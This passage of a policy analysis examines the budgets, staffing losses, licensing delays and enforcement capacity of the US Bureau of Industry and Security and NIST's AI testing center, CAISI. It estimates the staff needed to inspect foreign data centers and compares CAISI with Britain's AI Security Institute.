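The strongest legal objection concerns BIS's treatment of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster finds that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of these projects. Companies had relied on BIS's published opinions when they built the data centers. BIS can reply that the opinions covered the service of providing computing power and contained no promise that a chip's later uses would be free of control. That argument is reasonable for new projects but harsh on a company that followed the bureau's advice in 2024.

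Companies can also complain about speed. BIS released the 132-page rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later, with public comment to follow. ECRA allows this, and with good reason, since buyers with months of warning could have rushed to fill their data centers. That reason is weaker here because the press had already reported that the rule was coming. BIS could at least have asked a few operators in confidence how they would count linked sites.

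Exporters add, as Huang told the Senate, that they can't police customers several steps away. He has a point about chips that pass through three resellers. But the new control also puts duties on the data center, which knows whom it bills, and a supplier is responsible only for what it knows or has good reason to suspect. Nvidia had enough information to stop selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, 17 months before the rule.

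Operators in the five named countries have a different complaint. A Malaysian-owned data center now has to wait for a license for chips that an American-owned competitor in the same country can receive with only a report. BIS can argue that a company with an American parent is easier to investigate and punish. But the exemption also helps American cloud companies, and American ownership is an imperfect sign that a company will follow the rules. One of the three people charged in December cofounded a server maker in California.

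## Money, staff and expertise in the two agencies

BIS's budget stayed flat for three years while the agency took on oversight of AI chips, model weights and foreign data centers. Congress gave it $191 million for each of fiscal years 2023, 2024 and 2025 (a US fiscal year starts on October 1 of the previous calendar year). Congress raised this to $235 million for 2026, and the Trump administration has asked for $450 million for 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. NIST's budget is several times larger, but less than 1% of it goes to the agency's AI testing center.

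| Fiscal year | BIS | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $191 million | $1,627 million |
| 2024 | $191 million | $1,460 million |
| 2025 | $191 million | $1,157 million |
| 2026 | $235 million | $1,847 million |
| 2027 (request) | $450 million | $854 million |

The swings in NIST's total budget have little to do with AI. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that the 2026 figure includes $663 million for local projects that members of Congress chose. The 2027 request would drop those projects and end a $175 million program that helps small manufacturers.

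### Where the bureau's new money would go

The administration first sought a large increase for the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2025, when the bureau's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) asked for $303 million and 830 positions, up from 585. A House committee's bill included the full amount, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025), but Congress granted less than half of the increase. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* reports that the 2027 request is for 1,077 positions.

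Most of the new money would pay for enforcement. Kessler asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 to raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its positions from 299 to 669. The number of enforcement officials abroad would rise from 25 to 65. A year earlier, BIS had 12 export control officers overseas.

The bureau's best argument is its caseload. In the 2026 request it put the average at 23 cases per field agent (26 in another passage), while FBI and Homeland Security agents who do similar work handle 6 to 10. BIS had about 150 criminal investigators and wanted 193 more:

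150 × 23 ÷ (150 + 193) ≈ 10 cases each

That barely reaches the top of the range, and only if the new agents find no new cases. They would presumably find some, since BIS said its agents were too busy to pursue many potential violations.

Lutnick told a House subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The request was for nearly $152 million to fund 290 agents and 23 support specialists, or about $485,000 per person. BIS imposed $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, which would easily cover the request. But the 2024 total was about $16 million, and one settlement with the chip design company Cadence accounted for $95 million of the 2025 figure. Income from fines depends on a few very large cases, and their number won't necessarily double if BIS doubles its agents.

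Licensing would gain much less than enforcement from the $215 million increase that the U.S. Commerce Department requested. Enforcement would get $179 million, and investigations that lead to import tariffs would get $20 million. Another $11.7 million would pay for 38 engineers and other technical experts, who would mainly support enforcement by determining whether exported items had needed a license and testifying about it in court. In 2025 BIS had 33 technical staff doing this work for all controlled products, including chemicals, biological equipment and computers. It doesn't report how many of them have AI expertise.

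### Staff who left

BIS has had trouble keeping people in the positions its budget pays for. Its headcount fell by 101, or 19%, between 2024 and April 2026, according to government personnel data in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by Transport Topics. That implies about 430 remaining employees, so filling 1,077 positions would mean hiring about 650 people. BIS hoped to add 100 by July.

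The losses were worst where the bureau needs technical judgment. Export Administration, the unit that writes rules and reviews licenses, lost nearly a fifth of its 218 employees, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licenses. Ten of its 12 most senior posts changed hands after the start of 2025, some more than once. Nine of the officials who left had worked at BIS for at least a decade. The office that coordinated export controls with allied governments had no staff.

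The staff who left the bureau are hard to replace because few people outside the government know how to turn a chip's technical features into an export rule. A person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and didn't want to change how they worked under Trump, which may be true of some.

The problem also predates 2025. The Government Accountability Office found that BIS had done no long-term workforce planning since 2016, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). Without such planning, an agency can't easily tell Congress which skills it lacks, so it is likely to ask for more of the same kinds of staff.

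### How slow did licensing become?

BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*. In fiscal 2023 it had processed nearly 38,000, at an average of 38 days. Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a July 2026 letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, contrasted the two averages and blamed the current leadership. But the average for 2024, Biden's last full year, was already 60 days. Nearly all of the increase therefore came before Trump returned to office. (Her figure for lost staff, roughly 20%, is for the whole Commerce Department, though it happens to be close to the bureau's own.)

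The average can still leave out a backlog, because it covers only the applications that BIS has finished. If the bureau decides 80 applications in 40 days each and leaves another 20 untouched for 300 days, its average is 40 days.

Companies describe much longer waits. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56% of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and a third reported more than 300. The survey had only 31 substantive responses, and frustrated exporters were probably the most likely to answer. The US-China Business Council (2026) found that 36% of companies had lost at least tens of millions of dollars to delays, and that 73% of those with delayed licenses had lost sales to Chinese competitors. Its percentages are all multiples of one eleventh, so they may come from as few as 11 companies. The surveys are good evidence that delays hurt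 some exporters badly, but not of how many were hurt.

Staff losses were only one cause of the drop in license processing. In early February 2025, BIS put applications on hold while it waited for political appointees, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). A pause was still in effect in March, and a 43-day government shutdown followed in the autumn. Applications also fell by about 15% from 2024 to 2025, but two people familiar with the data told Bloomberg that processed licenses fell by about 25%. If both figures are right, processing fell more than demand did.

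Kessler's role is disputed. Several people told Bloomberg that he insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, which his predecessors rarely did. At 30,500 applications a year, BIS decides about 122 each working day, so spending two minutes on each would take Kessler about four hours a day. The person familiar with the bureau's operations said tighter control had not caused a backlog.

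Stricter review can also be worth a delay. BIS says it granted only 16 licenses for companies on the Entity List in the last three quarters of 2025, while the Biden administration granted over 2,100. Stricter review would justify slow decisions on sensitive exports to China, but it is a weaker defense of the 76-day average that the Semiconductor Industry Association reported for chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain in the first half of 2025.

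### Nine months without an Entity List addition

BIS added 465 names to the Entity List in 2023 and 142 in 2025. Warren wrote on July 29, 2026 that it had added none since October 9, 2025. CSIS called this the longest gap since 2008, according to S&P Global.

A shortage of staff doesn't explain the gap well. Warren cites a Reuters report that officials had already identified more than 100 companies as security risks, including DeepSeek, and that BIS held off on listing them. The investigative work was largely done, so listing the companies required only a decision by the committee that controls the list and a notice in the Federal Register.

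Trade policy explains BIS's reluctance to add Chinese companies to the Entity List better than its budget does. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to certain companies owned by listed parties. China responded with sweeping controls on rare earth magnets, and BIS suspended the extension for a year as part of the truce that Trump and Xi Jinping reached in October. Adding more Chinese companies to the list could have endangered that truce. Holding back may have been reasonable, since American industry needs the magnets, but a larger enforcement budget would not have changed the decision.

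### NIST's small testing center

NIST also lost more than 700 people in 2025, about a fifth of its workforce, according to APS News (2026). Only about 80 of them used the government's deferred resignation program, which paid employees for several months after they stopped working. NIST told its advisers that by June 2025 acting officials were running many of its units, including the office that coordinates its standards work.

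AI was one of the few areas that grew. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 81 AI positions in 2025, 93 in 2026 and 127 in the 2027 request. Over the same years, AI funding rises from $51 million to $56 million and then $73 million. AI is the only program for which NIST requested an increase.

CAISI, which ABC News called "tiny" in November 2026, has a base budget of $11 million, and the request would add $16 million. Gates and Szakal put the total at $28 million, while the submission puts it at $27 million. NIST doesn't count the center's staff separately. If staff are proportional to funding, about 18 of the 93 AI positions belong to CAISI, and the 34 new ones would almost triple its staff.

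CAISI wants to hire for skills it thinks it lacks, including five AI research scientists, five AI evaluations scientists and two senior specialists in cyberattacks. The list of new jobs includes no biologist or chemist by title, although the request cites chemical and biological threats as reasons for the money. CAISI may plan to borrow those skills from elsewhere in NIST, but the same request would cut NIST's biotechnology program by 35%.

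Salaries and benefits account for about $5 million of the $16 million. Much of the rest would pay for research contracts, equipment and other services, which makes sense for an office that has to run models thousands of times, often at commercial prices.

NIST told Congress that with the extra money, CAISI would publish eight evaluation reports in 2027, rising to 12 a year by 2029. Without it, the center would publish four or five. The administration sent Congress this plan in spring 2026, shortly before it told the center to pause its public reports.

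The center's leaders also kept changing. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in February 2025. The White House removed Collin Burns in April 2026 after learning that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. When Chris Fall resigned in July, a Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that his appointment had always been temporary. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

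### The hours needed to inspect 200 data centers

The November 2026 rule gave BIS more to check in foreign data centers, including who uses the chips. In fiscal 2025 the bureau completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries. Its 12 officers abroad did about 88% of them, or about 135 each. An officer with 1,600 working hours a year, after holidays, leave and training, can spend about 12 hours on each check, including travel and paperwork.

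A data center takes longer than a warehouse. Suppose that BIS wants to inspect 200 of them once a year, and assume these hours for each:

| Task | Staff | Hours per site |
|---|---|---|
| Match sales, shipping and ownership records | One analyst | 24 |
| Travel, count servers and switch some on | Two officers and one engineer, 16 hours each | 48 |
| Check who rents the computing power | One analyst | 40 |
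| Write the report and follow up | One officer | 16 |
| Total | | 128 |

200 × 128 = 25,600 hours

25,600 ÷ 1,600 = 16 full-time staff

BIS would need six officers, two engineers and eight analysts for the program. Its 2027 request averages about $450,000 per enforcement position, so these 16 positions would cost roughly $7 million a year, or 4% of the increase BIS wants for enforcement. With its 2025 staff, however, BIS would have had to use half its officers abroad, and checking each data center would have displaced four ordinary checks.

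The estimate depends most on how long the analysts' work takes. If finding out whether a customer is training a language model or recommending videos takes 160 hours instead of 40, the total rises to 31 people, 23 of them analysts. Most of the positions BIS has requested are for criminal investigators, who have different skills.

Officers also have to be in the right places. In mid-2025, BIS had officers in Beijing, Hong Kong, New Delhi, Singapore, Frankfurt, Istanbul, Dubai, Ottawa, Helsinki and Taipei. Of the five countries the November rule singled out, only Singapore had a resident officer. Reuters reported that summer that posts in China were vacant.

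### Ways to get expertise quickly

In December 2023 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, gave agencies "direct hire" authority for certain AI jobs through 2028. This speeds up hiring by letting managers appoint any qualified applicant without ranking all the candidates or giving preference to veterans. It costs almost nothing, but it doesn't raise salaries. NIST budgeted $143,913 for most of its new scientists and $169,279 for the senior ones, while leading AI companies often pay several times as much. Executive Order 14409 also directed the Office of Personnel Management to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, according to the Congressional Research Service, but relied on existing appropriations.

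Agencies can avoid some of the pay problem by borrowing staff. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a university, state government or nonprofit can lend an employee to a federal agency for two years, extendable to four. The law doesn't cover loans from AI companies. The two organizations negotiate who pays. A professor of computer security can join without giving up a permanent job, but the agency loses that person's experience when the loan ends.

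Research agreements give an agency inexpensive access to companies' expertise. Under a 1986 law, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment to joint research with a company, but not money, while the company can contribute all three. NIST's center, for example, obtained Scale AI's chemistry benchmark through a research agreement. In return, a company gets some say over what the agency works on, and usually protection for its confidential data. An agency that can't afford to do the work alone has little leverage to negotiate either of these terms.

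Federally funded research centers are more independent of AI companies, which is why the Federation of American Scientists wanted them to check the NSA's judgments. NIST already sponsors one for cybersecurity, which MITRE runs. These centers can supply a team with security clearances faster than an agency can hire one, but the government pays the centers' overhead as well as staff salaries. The 2027 budget request includes about $3 million more for research contracts. That would pay for seven experts for a year, assuming each costs $400,000.

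BIS could also rely on NIST, as Kessler suggested when Congress asked him who had assessed Anthropic's model. The Economy Act lets one federal agency pay another for services. If BIS spent 1% of its requested enforcement increase this way, the $1.8 million would cover eight or nine testers at NIST's salaries. This is probably the cheapest option, because the two agencies report to the same Secretary and NIST already knows how to test models. But BIS would give up control over the testing, since it would have to wait its turn and the White House could redirect the testers.

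AI tools could save licensing officers time, mainly by sorting applications. Say that 1% of the 30,500 applications would lead to diversion, and a tool flags 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones:

Dangerous applications flagged: 305 × 0.90 ≈ 275

Harmless applications flagged: 30,195 × 0.05 ≈ 1,510

With the tool, officers could examine about 1,785 applications closely instead of 30,500, but about 30 dangerous ones would get through with little scrutiny. BIS would also struggle to measure the tool's accuracy, because it checks only a small share of exports after delivery and doesn't know which past approvals ended in diversion. GAO found the information spread across several classified and unclassified systems, some of which few Defense and Energy staff can open. A tool that uses only the unclassified file will miss what the intelligence agencies know about the buyer. If BIS rented the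 model from a leading AI company, it would be giving trade secrets from license applications to a company it may have to regulate.

### The British comparison

Britain's AI Security Institute does much the same work as CAISI and also lacks the power to demand models. It began in 2023 as a government task force with £100 million. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year (about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound). That is eight times CAISI's base budget and three times what CAISI would get under the 2027 request.

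The difference in pay is smaller. The British institute advertised technical jobs in 2025 at £65,000 to £145,000, or about $86,000 to $193,000. Those figures included a special allowance on top of ordinary civil service salaries, which nearly doubled the pay of junior staff. NIST's planned salaries fall within the same range. Some researchers will accept much less than a company would pay if the work is interesting and they have enough computing power and good colleagues.

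Britain was also more willing to hire from the companies it tests. The institute recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind as its chief scientist and Jade Leung from OpenAI as its chief technology officer. The White House removed Burns for a similar background, during its legal fight with his former employer, Anthropic. After his removal, other candidates from Anthropic, and perhaps from its competitors, had reason to think that leaving a company for CAISI was risky.

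### Is the main problem money or leadership?

Gregory Allen, a CSIS researcher who studies export controls, told Bloomberg that failing to invest in BIS was "penny-wise and pound-foolish". The caseloads and the comparison with Britain support his view. A dozen officers are too few to monitor the world's trade in AI chips, and $11 million is too little for a testing center to run large uplift trials on every new model.

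Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, blamed the leadership's "baseless distrust and marginalization of career staff". Keith Self, the Republican who questioned Kessler about the bureau's policies in July, had similar doubts. Their explanation is the better one for most of what went wrong after 2025. It costs very little to add a company that officials have already investigated to the Entity List, or to publish a test that CAISI has already run. In both cases someone decided not to, and the licensing pause was also a decision. Miller & Chevalier found BIS "relatively inactive" on export controls for most of Trump's first year and a half, a period in which the bureau's budget rose by 23%.

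The two problems are connected, because leadership decisions can destroy expertise that takes years to rebuild, even with funding. BIS can recruit semiconductor engineers, but new hires won't remember how Nvidia got around the 2022 rule or why officials chose the thresholds that replaced it. Even if Congress fully funded the 2027 request, the licensing unit would still be short of engineers with that experience. More money would help most with enforcement abroad and model testing, where there is more work than the staff can handle. It would do little about the Entity List or the unpublished research.

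### Depending on the companies

Both agencies get much of their knowledge from the companies they oversee. CAISI needs developers to supply unreleased models with the safeguards turned off, and it may soon borrow Anthropic's staff and computing power. BIS relies on Nvidia's sales data to check export limits, and it acted against Fable 5 after a report from Amazon.

Some reliance on developers is unavoidable, since nobody knows a model better than its developer. The agency coming to see the problem as the company does is a greater risk than the company lying. If a developer's engineers help design the test, they will naturally test for the dangers they have already thought of. A small agency may also hesitate to publish an embarrassing result about a company whose help it will soon need, and an official who hopes to work for that company later has a personal reason to hesitate.

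Excluding people with industry experience would be a poor way to prevent conflicts of interest, because most people who have built frontier models did so at a handful of companies. Federal ethics rules already deal with part of the problem. For a year, employees generally have to stay out of matters that involve a recent employer, and they can't work on matters that affect their own investments. But only five developers are known to have testing agreements with CAISI, so a director who had just left one of them would have to hand over a large part of the center's work to a deputy.

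A larger permanent staff would make these recusals easier to manage and let CAISI repeat a developer's tests with its own tasks and computers, as it did with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. BIS could similarly compare Nvidia's sales records with server makers' orders and its own inspections. That would take analysts, and BIS's 2027 budget request includes far fewer analysts than agents.
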